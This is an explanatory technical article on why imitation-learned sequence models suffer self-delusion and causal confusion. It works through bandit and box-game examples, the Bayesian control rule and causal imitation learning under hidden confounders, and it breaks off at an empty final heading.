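# Self-delusion and causal confusion in models trained to imitate agents

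## What does a model learn when it is trained to copy an agent?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an expert, a person or program that already has the skill. The expert might be a driver, a robot operator, a game-playing program or the author of a text. In behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers pair each situation the expert faced with the action the expert chose, and train a model by supervised learning to predict the action from the situation. When the model is used, it takes the actions it predicts. Engineers don't give the model the expert's goal or a score for success.

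Behavioral cloning is old and widely used. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of learned driving with ALVINN, a 1980s neural network that turned road images into steering commands, and goes on to PilotNet, a later network that learned from human drivers to control a car on real roads. Cloning is also a foundation of large-scale robot control today, according to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026). *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that language models are clones too, because a model that learns to predict the next word of human writing imitates writers, with words as the actions. Such a model is a sequence model, which predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. In driving and robotics, the sequence alternates between actions and the observations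 that followed them.

### What a perfect predictor converges to

The data for cloning are trajectories, each a list of situations and actions x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂ and so on up to the last step H. Training on them produces a policy π, which gives every action a in every situation x a probability π(a | x). The policy is usually judged by its log-loss, which for one recorded action is −log π(a | x), the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the action the expert took. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, 0.7 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so it is largest when the policy was confident that the expert would not take that action.

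Suppose that in situations that look alike, the expert turns left in a fraction p of cases and right in the rest, and the policy assigns probability q to turning left. The average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), that is, when q = p. A policy that minimizes this loss therefore reproduces the expert's frequencies. If the expert turns left 70 times in 100, the policy turns left with probability 0.7, regardless of why the expert turned right the other 30 times.

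Often the reason is something the imitator cannot observe. A human driver knows the destination, while the camera records only the road. Write θ for this hidden information and o for what the imitator does observe. The best clone is then an average over everything θ might have been:

π_clone(a | o) = Σ_θ P(θ | o) · π_expert(a | o, θ)

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this result, which they call policy averaging, and show how badly the averaged policy can perform. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight to it. The imitator can see only a few squares ahead, and the training data favour neither side, so it wanders, stepping left or right with probability one half each until an end comes into view. A sensible agent with the same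 limited view would pick a direction, walk until it could see the end, and turn round if the goal wasn't there. The expert never demonstrated this search because it already knew where the goal was.

In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent chooses among four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the agent must find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every time. The expert knows the order and always gets 2. The clone does not know it, so it picks among the three at random and averages (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −2/3. An agent that ignored the expert and worked out the code would get 1. The imitation gap is the difference in performance between an expert and the best imitator that lacks the expert's hidden information, although Weihs and colleagues use the term for the difference between the two policies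 themselves. Better prediction cannot close the performance gap here, because the clone already predicts as well as its observations allow.

### Open loop and closed loop

Engineers can test a clone in two ways. In open-loop testing, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes it, they hold back some of the recordings and compare the model's predictions with what the expert did. In closed-loop testing, they let the model drive a real or simulated car and watch how it performs. (Roboticists also use "open loop" for a robot that executes several planned actions without taking new observations in between.) Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat. The survey cites experiments by Codevilla and co-workers on 45 driving models, and warns that a model with a good open-loop score may still drive badly, though some open-loop measures track driving ability better than others.

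*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a policy trained to copy an expert driver in a simulator. The policy receives the last quarter of a second of camera images, laser scans, vehicle readings and lane positions, and outputs throttle, brake and steering. During training, these inputs all come from the expert's drive. Once the policy has control, each action changes the simulated car's position and therefore the next input. A small steering error moves the car slightly off the expert's line, where there is less training data and the next error is likely to be larger.

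Foster and colleagues give the standard bound on how much reward the clone can lose this way. If L is the clone's average error rate on the expert's situations, R the most reward available in a run, and H the number of steps, the clone falls short of the expert by at most about R · H · L. With up to one unit of reward per step, R equals H and the bound grows with the square of the length. An error rate of 1% then permits a loss of about 1 unit out of 10 in a ten-step task, and of all 100 in a hundred-step task. They improve on this by proving that, for a deterministic expert and a policy that uses one set of parameters throughout, cloning with the log-loss needs a number of demonstrations that grows only in proportion to H. That guarantee assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's own. Hidden information breaks the assumption, because no rule defined on the imitator's observations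 can reproduce choices that depended on θ.

A low loss also doesn't determine how the policy will act, even with unlimited data. Park and Levine built simulated manipulation tasks with scripted demonstrators that move somewhat as humans do, and trained policies on a continuous stream of fresh demonstrations, which rules out overfitting. When they gave several policies the same inputs on different numerical scales, the training and validation scores were almost indistinguishable, but the success rates differed substantially. When they added the recent past to the policy's input, the policy fitted the demonstrations better but could perform worse. They offer causal confusion as one of two explanations and don't claim to have decided between them.

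### Reading a barometer and moving its needle

When a clone acts, it can drift away from the expert's situations. A second problem concerns what an action is evidence of, which a barometer can illustrate. When air pressure falls, a barometer's reading drops and a storm often follows, but the barometer does not cause the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes this example from Jeffrey's 1969 work. Air pressure is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other.

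Someone who sees that a barometer's needle is low should expect bad weather. This is conditioning, which means updating beliefs on an observed value and treating it as evidence about its causes. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger learns nothing about the weather. The push is an intervention, written do(a), which sets a value from outside its usual causes. An intervention is still evidence about effects, so if an alarm rings whenever the needle is low, the person pushing it should expect the alarm. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Intervening on a variable deletes the arrows that lead into it and leaves the others in place.

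Suppose pressure is low on 30% of days, the needle always shows the pressure correctly, and storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. Then P(storm | needle low) is 0.8, but P(storm | do(needle low)) is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275, the overall probability of a storm on any day.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that setting a barometer's needle by hand breaks its correlation with storms only if the setting doesn't depend on the pressure. If an experimenter checks the pressure and sets the needle to match, the correlation remains. An expert in a recording is like that experimenter, because the expert's actions depend on θ and so carry information about it. A clone that samples an action from its predictions is more like someone who sets the needle by rolling dice.

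Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, identify self-delusion as the failure that follows when a model ignores this difference. A sequence model samples an action, adds it to its history, and updates on it as though an expert who knew θ had chosen it. The action holds no information about θ, so the model bases its later predictions and actions on evidence it doesn't have.

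Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy relies on something that accompanied the expert's action without causing it, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Park and Levine mention a robot policy that repeats its previous action, which in the demonstrations usually resembled the next one.

Self-delusion can arise even in a model that predicts the expert perfectly, and it begins only when the model acts. Causal confusion is already present when training ends, because the policy has learned to respond to the wrong inputs, though it may do no harm until the policy has control. Ortega and colleagues also distinguish self-delusion from the ordinary problem of confounded observations.

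### Outcome pursuit and correlation tracking

A model trained to copy a purposeful expert will look purposeful in familiar situations, whether it has learned outcome pursuit or correlation tracking. Outcome pursuit means changing actions when necessary to keep reaching an outcome. Correlation tracking means following the cues that accompanied the expert's actions, whether or not the outcome follows. For example, if a lever that has always delivered food stops doing so and a chain beside it now delivers food, a model that pursues the outcome will switch to pulling the chain once it detects the change, whereas one that tracks correlations will keep pressing the lever as long as the lever and its surroundings look the same.

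The first definition draws on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any valve, but it would not adjust to a wider pipe. A thermostat would not adapt either. If someone rewired its heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. The paper's main example is a mouse on slippery ice. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese were instead on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that knew of the change would go left and still get the cheese with probability 0.7. A clone that had learned only "go right"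 from the old recordings would get it with probability 0.3.

Most trained policies fail this test. Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy with frozen parameters is in general not an agent, because it would change only if somebody retrained it, and that the training process together with the policy is a better candidate. The verdict is less clear for a policy that reads a long history, because its behaviour can change within a single run while its parameters stay fixed, and the test can still measure that change.

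Psychologists have used such tests on animals for decades to separate goal-directed action from habit. The review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes an experiment in which an animal learns to press a lever for a food pellet, then starts getting pellets whether it presses or not. The animal presses less. Other experimenters make the reward worthless, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill beforehand, or set up the task so that responding prevents the reward. Habitual behavior should stay more or less the same under all of these changes.

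Results on habits are harder to interpret. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report the failure described in the title and add that researchers have struggled to reproduce in people the shift from goal-directed to habitual behaviour that long training produces in animals. Turner and Balleine (2023) argue in *Stimulus control of habits* that demonstrating a habit requires showing that the stimulus controls the response, as well as ruling out goal-directed control. The same caution applies to clones. A policy that keeps pressing the dead lever may be tracking a cue, but it may also have had no way to detect that the lever was dead, or may not have learned how to pull a chain. The case for correlation tracking is much stronger if the behaviour follows the cue when the cue is moved.

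An expert's recordings are rarely enough to determine whether a model learns to pursue the expert's goal or to repeat its usual action, because in most of them the usual action produces the usual result. In recordings of the mouse with its cheese on the right, "go where the cheese probably is" and "go right" give the same probability to every recorded action. They therefore have the same log-loss, no matter how many recordings of this kind are added. Kenton and colleagues similarly object that an earlier definition of agency could count the rock as an agent because it considers only what a system actually does.

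Recordings in which something goes wrong are more useful. Park and Levine had their scripted demonstrators make occasional mistakes and recover from them, so the training data include at least some examples of an expert changing course to reach the same goal. But a clone may learn each recovery only as another response to a cue, such as reaching down when a block is on the floor. To test whether it has learned to pursue the goal or only to respond to cues, an experimenter has to stop actions from having their usual results in a way the demonstrations did not cover, give the clone the means to detect this, and let it act.

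## How can a model mistake its own action for evidence?

Drivers who have heard a forecast of ice slow down even where they can't see any. Someone who watches a recording of the drive without having heard the forecast can infer from a fast speed that the road is probably clear. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, point out that a model trained to imitate such drivers could draw the same conclusion from its own speed when it drives. But the model chose that speed without hearing a forecast, so the speed is not evidence about the state of the road.

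A model trained to predict experts learns to treat an action as evidence of what the person acting knows. This inference is correct when an expert chose the action, but the model also makes it when it chose the action itself, and then the inference is wrong. A game with two boxes shows why this happens.

### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega and colleagues devised the game as a minimal example of self-delusion. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. Here θ is the box with the prize, a is the box the expert opens and o is what is inside the opened box. The recordings show a and o but not θ, and the expert finds the prize in every recording.

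A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time, so P(a) = 1/2, and that the prize always follows. As a prediction of the expert, this is faultless. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives the location of the prize:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

Now suppose the model chooses a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it samples from P(a), which gives each box probability 1/2. If it samples box 1, it adds a = 1 to its history, applies the same formula and again gets probability 1 that the prize is in box 1. It would be equally certain of box 2 if it had sampled that instead. The model therefore always predicts the prize's location with certainty, but is wrong half the time.

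The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The model chose without knowing θ, so its choice was equally likely under both arrangements and cannot favour one of them. The belief about θ therefore stays where it was, P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2, and the two predictions come apart:

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

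After the model has looked inside the box, it can update on what it found. The two ways of treating the action give two posteriors, or updated beliefs, about θ (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"):

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken this action. That factor belongs in the calculation only if an expert, rather than the model, took the action. The action still appears in the last factor of both formulas, because what the model finds depends on which box it opened. Ortega and colleagues say that a model can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

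Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. With the second formula, it learns that the prize is in box 2. The first formula gives both arrangements probability zero, because the frog could not be in box 1 if the prize were there, and the expert would not have opened box 1 if the prize were in box 2. No recording contains such a history, so training does not determine what a network would predict after it.

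You can't tell from the recordings alone which formula is right, because that depends on what caused what. If a stagehand waited until someone had picked a box and then slipped the prize into it, the recordings would look exactly the same, with each box opened half the time and a prize found every time. But the choice would then determine where the prize is, so the model's certainty would be justified. Ortega and colleagues make the same point formally by showing that if a comes before θ in the causal order, then P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ | a).

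### The Bayesian control rule

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed this argument for adaptive control before it was applied to sequence models. In adaptive control, an engineer must design a controller for a machine or environment whose behaviour is partly unknown. In their paper *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), the engineer has a list of possible environments and an expert controller designed for each. One of these is the true environment, but nobody knows which. The engineer must combine the experts into a single controller that behaves as much as possible like the expert for the true environment.

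The standard measure of how far a controller is from the right expert is relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data with the wrong probabilities. For pure prediction, the best solution by this measure is a Bayesian mixture, which raises or lowers each expert's weight according to how well that expert predicted the data. When the controller also acts, the same method uses the controller's own actions as data for updating the weights. An expert then gains weight when the controller does what that expert would do, even though the controller chose the action itself.

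Ortega and Braun explain the mistake with the example of a statistician modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number and updates her beliefs about its source, then draws a second number from her own model. She would never treat this second number as data, since it only reflects what she already believed. But suppose the source then produces a third number that depends on the second. She needs the second number to work out what the third implies about the source. So she has to treat the second number as a cause of the third, but not as evidence about the source.

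Treating past actions in this way and minimizing relative entropy again gives what Ortega and Braun call the Bayesian control rule. With θ for the unknown environment, the weights are

P(θ | do(a₁ … a_t), o₁ … o_t) ∝ P(θ) · P(o₁ | θ, a₁) · … · P(o_t | θ, history, a_t)

and the controller takes each action with the average probability that the experts give it, using these weights. Only observations change the weights. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) describes the aim as predicting the observations, which are effects, from the actions, which are their causes, instead of predicting both together.

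Ortega and Braun compared the two controllers in a simulation with two possible environments. In one, the expert outputs 1 with probability 0.9, and the environment responds with 1 with probability 0.6 whatever the expert does. The other is the same with 0 and 1 swapped. Over a thousand simulated runs, the controller that conditioned on its own actions sometimes settled on the right expert and sometimes on the wrong one, while the controller that followed the control rule always settled on the right one. Each action shifts the first controller's odds between the two experts by a factor of 9, but each observation shifts them by a factor of only 1.5, so its first few random choices largely decide the result. The second controller learns only from the observations, so it takes longer. These factors imply that it needs nearly sixty steps on average to reach odds of 99 to 1, whereas the first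 controller, once it is repeating itself, shifts its odds by that much in about three.

Engineers who train agents with reinforcement learning have rarely had to think about this problem. In their models, an action is an input chosen from outside the model, so P(a | θ) never appears in the formulas. Sequence models include this term because they assign probabilities to both actions and observations.

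### How the error grows in a five-armed bandit

In the box game, a single action creates complete certainty. Usually an expert's action is a weaker clue and feedback keeps arriving, which might expose the model's mistake. Ortega and colleagues test this with a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine whose levers, or arms, pay out at different rates. One of the five arms is the best, and its number, θ, stays the same throughout a run. The expert knows θ but pulls the best arm only with probability 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25.

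The table shows the probability that a given arm is the best one, before and after one pull of that arm. Its figures, and those in the rest of this calculation, are computed from these parameters. Ortega and colleagues do not report them.

| | Action counts as evidence (conditioning) | Action does not count (intervention) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a pull with no reward | 0.33 | 0.08 |
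| After a pull with a reward | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The 0.33 comes from multiplying the prior, the probability of the action and the probability of no reward. If this arm is the best, the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03. If one of the other four arms is the best, it is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015, which adds up to 0.06 across the four. This arm's share of the total is 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33. Without the probability of the action, the products are 0.05 for this arm and 0.60 for the other four combined, so its share is 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.08.

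The first column is correct for someone who watches the expert pull an arm and get nothing. They should raise their estimate of that arm to 0.33, because the expert probably had a good reason to pull it. The second column is correct for someone who pulled the arm at random, who should lower their estimate to 0.08. If a clone learns the first column and then acts, a failure raises its probability of pulling the same arm again from 0.20 to 0.27, when that probability should fall to 0.14.

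Log-odds make the error easier to follow over many pulls. The odds of an arm are the probability that it is the best divided by the probability that it isn't, and taking the logarithm turns the repeated multiplications in Bayes' rule into additions. Under conditioning, each pull of an arm adds ln(0.6/0.1) = ln 6 = 1.79 to its log-odds, whether or not a reward follows. A reward then adds ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10, and a missing reward subtracts 1.10. A wrong arm gives a reward only a quarter of the time, so its outcomes subtract 0.55 on average. Each pull of a wrong arm therefore raises its log-odds by an average of 1.24.

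Even an unrewarded pull raises the model's belief in the arm. The pull itself adds 1.79 to the log-odds and the missing reward subtracts 1.10, so the odds double. Ten unrewarded pulls would take the model's belief from 20% to 99.6%. If the model treated the same ten pulls as interventions, its belief would fall to about 1 in 236,000.

Each pull of the right arm adds 1.79 + 0.55 = 2.34 on average to its log-odds against a wrong arm, while each pull of a wrong arm adds only 1.24 to its log-odds against the right one. But the first pull is random and has a four in five chance of being a wrong arm, and every pull makes another pull of the same arm more likely. Once the model is nearly certain of a wrong arm, it imitates an expert who favours that arm, pulling it 60% of the time and the right arm 10%. Each round then adds 0.6 × 1.24 − 0.1 × 2.34 = 0.51 on average to the wrong arm's log-odds against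 the right one, so pulls of the right arm are too rare to undo the belief. In this state the model earns 0.30 per pull on average, compared with 0.35 for pulling arms at random and 0.55 for the expert.

Sufficiently reliable feedback would soon correct the delusion. If the best arm paid with probability 0.99 and the others with 0.01, the outcomes on a wrong arm would subtract 4.50 on average, far more than the 1.79 that each pull adds. The turning point, counting the occasional pulls of the right arm, is at reward probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7 (about 0.86 and 0.14), where an unrewarded pull exactly cancels the false evidence from having chosen the arm. Self-delusion can therefore persist even with feedback, as long as the feedback is weaker evidence about θ than the expert's actions are.

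### What the simulations found

Ortega and colleagues ran the bandit six times for twenty rounds each, three times with each kind of update. Arm 1 was the best arm. Of the three runs that conditioned on their actions, one settled on arm 1. Another pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and collected five rewards. The third settled on arm 2. It tried arm 1 once, in the tenth round, and got a reward, but went back to arm 2. It got no rewards in its final five rounds and still pulled arm 2 in four of them. The three runs that treated actions as interventions tried several arms early on, and pulled arm 1 in 14 of the 15 rounds that made up their last five rounds each.

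These runs illustrate the mechanism, but there are too few of them to measure it well. With two failures in three runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate goes from about 9% to 99%. If both kinds of update were equally likely to fail, two failures among six runs would still both occur in the three conditioning runs one time in five. The argument here rests on the derivation, and the runs mainly show what the failure looks like.

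Ortega and colleagues computed the probabilities exactly from a model they had written down, but a neural network trained on recordings might learn something else. Vuorio and colleagues tested this by training recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps, to clone the same expert on the same bandit. They used runs of 100 pulls, repeated the training with ten random seeds, and generated new demonstrations for every update so that the networks could not overfit.

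The networks gave the best arm almost the same probability as the exact conditioning formula does when the expert pulled the arms. They still followed the formula closely when they pulled the arms themselves, but they did much worse than the expert. The failure thus comes from learning the prediction task well. The formula is the best possible predictor on the expert's runs because the expert's actions are evidence about θ, and a network that ignored them would have a higher loss.

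The five-armed bandit result shows that ordinary training on demonstrations can produce self-delusion in a network whose designers never explicitly specified a θ. But the bandit is about the simplest possible task with hidden information, and the result does not indicate how large the effect is in driving or conversation.

### Acting on a guess

The control rule also has a simple interpretation as a way of acting. For the bandit, where the expert's choice depends only on θ, it can be written as

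P(a_{t+1} | do(a₁ … a_t), o₁ … o_t) = Σ_θ P(a_{t+1} | θ) · P(θ | do(a₁ … a_t), o₁ … o_t)

Like the formula for the best clone, this averages the expert's behaviour over θ. A program can sample from this average by first drawing one θ from the current beliefs, then drawing an action from what the expert would do if that θ were true. This is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson. People often use it as a rule of thumb for deciding when to try something new, but Ortega and colleagues stress that here it follows from the probabilities.

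A conditioning model also acts on a guess drawn from its beliefs, but it wrongly counts its earlier guesses as evidence when forming those beliefs. Once it stops doing so, an arm that fails becomes less likely to be drawn next, while untried arms keep a fair chance. The model then explores while it is uncertain and stops as it becomes sure, without being told to explore.

Ortega and Braun (2008) tested this on ten-lever bandits in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. The controller drew a payout rate for every lever from its current beliefs and pulled the lever with the highest draw. Over the long run it did about as well as a method based on Gittins indices, which are scores that combine a lever's expected payout with the value of learning more about it. The Gittins method earned considerably more in the early rounds but needed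 several hours of computation beforehand. The experts in that test were optimal, so the controller could become optimal too, whereas a clone of the erratic expert in the five-armed bandit levels off at that expert's 60%.

Ortega and Braun also prove that, with a finite list of candidates, the control rule eventually acts like the right expert if two conditions hold. First, the evidence against a wrong candidate must stay close enough to its average that a run of bad luck can't mislead the controller permanently. Second, if two candidates make the same predictions for everything the right expert would encounter, their experts must act alike. The second condition fails if, for example, two theories of a maze differ only about the east wing, and both experts stay in the west wing but follow different routes there. The controller can't learn which theory is true from what it sees in the west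 wing, so it may switch between the two routes forever.

Posterior sampling also cannot supply information that the imitator never receives. In the four-door example by Weihs and colleagues, an imitator that draws a guess about the order of the doors does no better than the averaging clone. In their corridor example, an imitator that draws a new guess about the goal's location at every step still wanders. Self-delusion would help there for a while. A clone that took a random first step to the left and remembered it would conclude that the goal was on the left and walk straight to that end. If the goal wasn't there, the clone's history would no longer match any demonstration. Drawing one guess and keeping it for many steps would produce the same steady walk without the false belief.

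The control rule specifies what a model should compute, but a trained network may only approximate it. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines the decision-pretrained transformer, a network trained to predict the best action from a record of earlier interactions, and two modified versions of it. Earlier theoretical work had described this kind of network as an implementation of posterior sampling, and its performance in bandits can come close to that of Thompson sampling. But in a simple bandit, a true posterior sampler should act the same on any two records with the same summary, meaning how often each arm was pulled and what rewards it gave. All three networks violated this condition in every setting tested. The modified versions also failed a second check, that beliefs should not drift in a predictable direction before new evidence comes in. Good scores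 on a bandit are therefore weak evidence that a network holds the right beliefs about θ.

### When the failure cannot arise

If the model can observe θ, there is no self-delusion. In the box game, a model that could see where the prize was would copy the expert and be right to expect the prize. Conditioning and intervening then lead to the same prediction, since an action cannot provide evidence about something the model already knows. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem largely disappears if the observations are rich enough to reveal the task. If the first camera image makes clear which of several objects the expert will pick up, the robot's own movements add no evidence about the target. Whether a task is like this has to be tested, and the answer can change in the middle of a run if the expert starts to rely on something the camera doesn't show.

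There is also no self-delusion if the hidden information doesn't affect what the expert does. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) captures this by measuring delusion as the relative entropy between a policy that sees the hidden state and a predictor that doesn't. By that measure, the delusion is 1 bit in the box game and 0.55 bits in the five-armed bandit. It would be zero for an expert who pulled all the arms equally often.

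Between these extremes, the size of the error depends on the relative strength of the two kinds of evidence. Vuorio and colleagues varied both in the bandit, from a perfectly reliable expert to a random one and from certain payouts to uninformative ones. Conditioning matched the expert only where the expert's choices were noisier than the payouts. This agrees with the turning point calculated above, where a missing reward cancels the evidence from a pull. Vuorio and colleagues also expect severe delusion where the hidden information affects everything the expert does but is only occasionally visible in the environment. For example, a driver who knows the road is icy slows down everywhere, but a car may travel a long way before it brakes or turns hard enough to slip.

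Imitating a better expert can therefore give worse results. Suppose the expert in the bandit always pulled the best arm, and the payouts stayed at 0.75 and 0.25. After a single pull, a conditioning clone would be certain that the arm it had chosen was the best. No run of missing rewards could change its belief, because an arm that pays 75% of the time can fail any number of times in a row. The clone would pull that arm forever. The arm would be the best one time in five, so the clone's average reward would be 0.35, the same as for someone who had never seen a demonstration.

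Causal confusion does not depend on hidden information in the way self-delusion does. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that Ortega and colleagues explicitly model a hidden confounder, whereas the main studies of causal confusion implicitly assume that the model can observe the confounder or that the observations contain it. A driving policy given the weather forecast would no longer infer the state of the road from its own speed, but it could still learn to brake because the brake light is on.

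## Why do more demonstrations not cure self-delusion, and what training does?

When a cloned policy performs badly, engineers often collect more demonstrations. This helps if the existing data covers too few situations or gives a poor estimate of the expert's habits, but it does not help against self-delusion. An expert who knew θ chose the actions in every demonstration, so training on more of them only gives the clone a more precise estimate of how much an expert's action reveals about θ. Effective remedies add data in which the actions were chosen without knowledge of θ, usually by the model itself.

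### Why a recording cannot continue after a different action

To learn how to act without knowing θ, a model needs examples of what the expert would do after an action the model chose. Ortega and colleagues consider how a trainer might try to get such examples from a fixed set of recordings. The trainer picks a recording, lets the model predict the first action and scores the prediction against what the expert did. Then the model samples an action. If that action differs from the recorded one, the trainer can't use the rest of the recording, because it shows what followed a different action.

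The trainer could look for another recording that begins with the model's action and continue from there, but that recording may come from an episode with a different θ. Suppose the recorded expert in the prize-or-frog game opened box 1 and found the prize, but the model samples box 2. Every recording that begins with box 2 comes from an episode in which the prize was in box 2. Switching to one of them therefore changes the prize's location from box 1 to the box the model chose.

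The expert in the five-armed bandit sometimes makes mistakes, so a large enough set of recordings contains every possible sequence of pulls and rewards. A lack of examples of mistakes therefore doesn't explain the self-delusion. In a million recordings, with the same probabilities as before, the expert starts with arm 3 in 200,000 and gets no reward in 90,000 of those. Arm 3 is the best arm in 30,000 of the 90,000, or 33%. If a model that knows nothing about θ plays a million new runs, it also starts with arm 3 in 200,000, but it gets no reward in 130,000 of those. Arm 3 is the best arm in only 10,000 of the 130,000, or 8%.

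The history "arm 3, no reward" is the same in both sets, but the episodes behind it are different. The probability of pulling the arm again, calculated earlier, is therefore 27% for the recorded expert and 14% for the model. Ten million recordings would give the same 27% with a smaller margin of error, and a larger network would fit the 27% more closely. This is why Ortega and colleagues say that the problem is not sparse data.

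Knowing more about the task and the expert can help, even though more recordings can't. Someone who knew that θ had five possible values and that the expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time could divide the expert's action probabilities out of Bayes' rule and arrive at 14%. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a trainer with only recordings has to add assumptions about the confounder, such as a list of hypotheses. In 2021 they called doing this when training a general sequence model an open problem.

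### What an imitator can learn from recordings alone

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) use a causal diagram of the task to work out when recordings of an expert are enough to match the expert's performance. They call that performance imitable if an imitator can use the recordings to compute a policy that earns the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every world that fits the diagram. The definition already allows for unlimited data, because it assumes the imitator knows the exact frequency of everything recorded.

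To apply their test, one deletes the arrows that leave the action in the diagram, then looks for a set of variables that the imitator can observe before acting and that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward. A path that stays open means that something unobserved influenced both the expert's action and the reward. If a blocking set exists, the imitator should clone the expert's action from those variables alone. If none exists, no policy can match the expert in every world that fits the diagram. A blocking set always exists when the imitator observes everything that the expert used, so ordinary behavior cloning is justified in that case.

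In one of their examples, drones film traffic from above. The recordings include the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver watches. In the numerical version, every variable has two values, and the driver always chooses the action that suits both the traffic and the light, earning a reward of 1. The light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the drone records. A clone that perfectly reproduces how often the driver takes each action therefore earns 0.5 on average, as would any other policy based on the drone's data. If the light affected only what the driver did, and not which action was best, the clone would match the driver's average reward.

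The test can also show that an imitator should ignore some information. In a variation on the highway example, the recordings include the braking of a car on the left. The tail light influences both drivers, while the weather influences the left car's braking and the reward. A clone that used only the front car's speed reproduced the expert's reward distribution almost exactly, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.0018. For a clone that also used the left car's braking, the difference was 0.2937. Unlike the expert's speed, this clone's speed depended on the weather, because it responded to braking that the weather had influenced.

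An imitator that fails the test may still be able to match the expert's reward, because the recorded frequencies contain information that the diagram leaves out. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the expert succeeds 82% of the time. The action affects the reward only through an intermediate variable that the recordings include. This makes it possible to calculate from the recordings that always taking one particular action, instead of copying the expert's choices, would succeed just as often.

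Sometimes the expert doesn't know all the hidden causes either. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline ticket pricing. The staff who set prices know about holidays and events that the dataset omits. Actual prices also vary with operating costs, which the staff don't know when they choose a profit margin. A clone that predicts prices from past prices learns to reproduce the effect of these costs as if the staff had intended it.

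Shao and colleagues remove this noise under two assumptions. The noise must be added to the action the expert intended, and noise at one moment must be independent of noise k steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago, written h_{t−k}, then says nothing about the current noise, though it still helps to predict the recent history h_t. This makes it what statisticians call an instrument, a variable that is related to an input but not to the hidden noise. The method looks for a policy π whose errors average to zero whatever the older history was:

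E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

In practice, one model learns to generate the latest k steps from the older history, and the policy then trains on the generated steps. For a run of T steps, the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

T² · (c · ε · ν + 2δ)

Here ε is the training error, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c depends on the distribution of the noise. The last term, δ, measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. In a simulated ticket market, with 40 recordings of 500 steps each, ordinary cloning, with or without a memory, earned little more than a random policy. The new method came closest to the expert, but once the noise lasted 20 steps, it did about as well as an older method that ignored the expert's private knowledge.

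The method needs no further contact with the expert or the environment, but it does not remove self-delusion. It trains a model to predict the intended action as well as possible from the expert's own history. Without noise, the result is a clone with a memory, which treats past actions as evidence. The bound does not rule out the resulting failure. In a five-armed bandit, the history contains no information about θ before the first pull, and δ is 0.8. Over 100 pulls, 2δT² is 16,000, although no policy could lose more than 100 if the best arm earned 1 per pull.

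### When the hidden information reveals itself over time

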